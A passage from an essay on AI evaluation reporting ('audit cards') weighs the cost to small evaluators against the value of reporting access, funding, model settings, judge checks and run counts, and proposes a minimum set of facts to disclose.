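Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that audit cards could burden small organisations and urgent evaluations, and that evaluators often lack resources already. A team with three days' access to a model could reasonably prefer another experiment to a longer report. Reuel and colleagues also worry that evaluators may have to enter the same facts in several forms. Their answer is software that collects the information from existing sources.

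The components that scored lowest in the Audit Cards survey, access and integrity, need no new experiments, however, so cost doesn't explain the worst gaps. An evaluator already knows how long it had the model and who paid, and can reuse most of a funding statement from one report to the next. The output limit and temperature missing from Reuel and colleagues' database are usually in the test's logs. One expert interviewed for Audit Cards gave two reasons why reports omit details about evaluators: lack of time, and a belief that the technical details are enough to show quality. Contracts may be a third reason, because some evaluators need the developer's permission to describe the contract's terms.

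Other items take a lot of time or money. If people need ten minutes to grade an answer, checking 100 of an automated judge's verdicts takes about 17 hours. Forty runs of a long hacking simulation cost four times as much as ten. A small evaluator without the time or money can still report that it did not measure the judge's errors, or that ten runs are too few to compare two models.

A sensible minimum for a small team would therefore be to report the facts it already has: the counts, the model version, the settings, the time allowed, the funding, and the developer's rights over the text. It can calculate an interval from the counts in a few minutes. Buyers and regulators who want extra work, such as human checks of the judge or repeated runs, should expect to pay for it.
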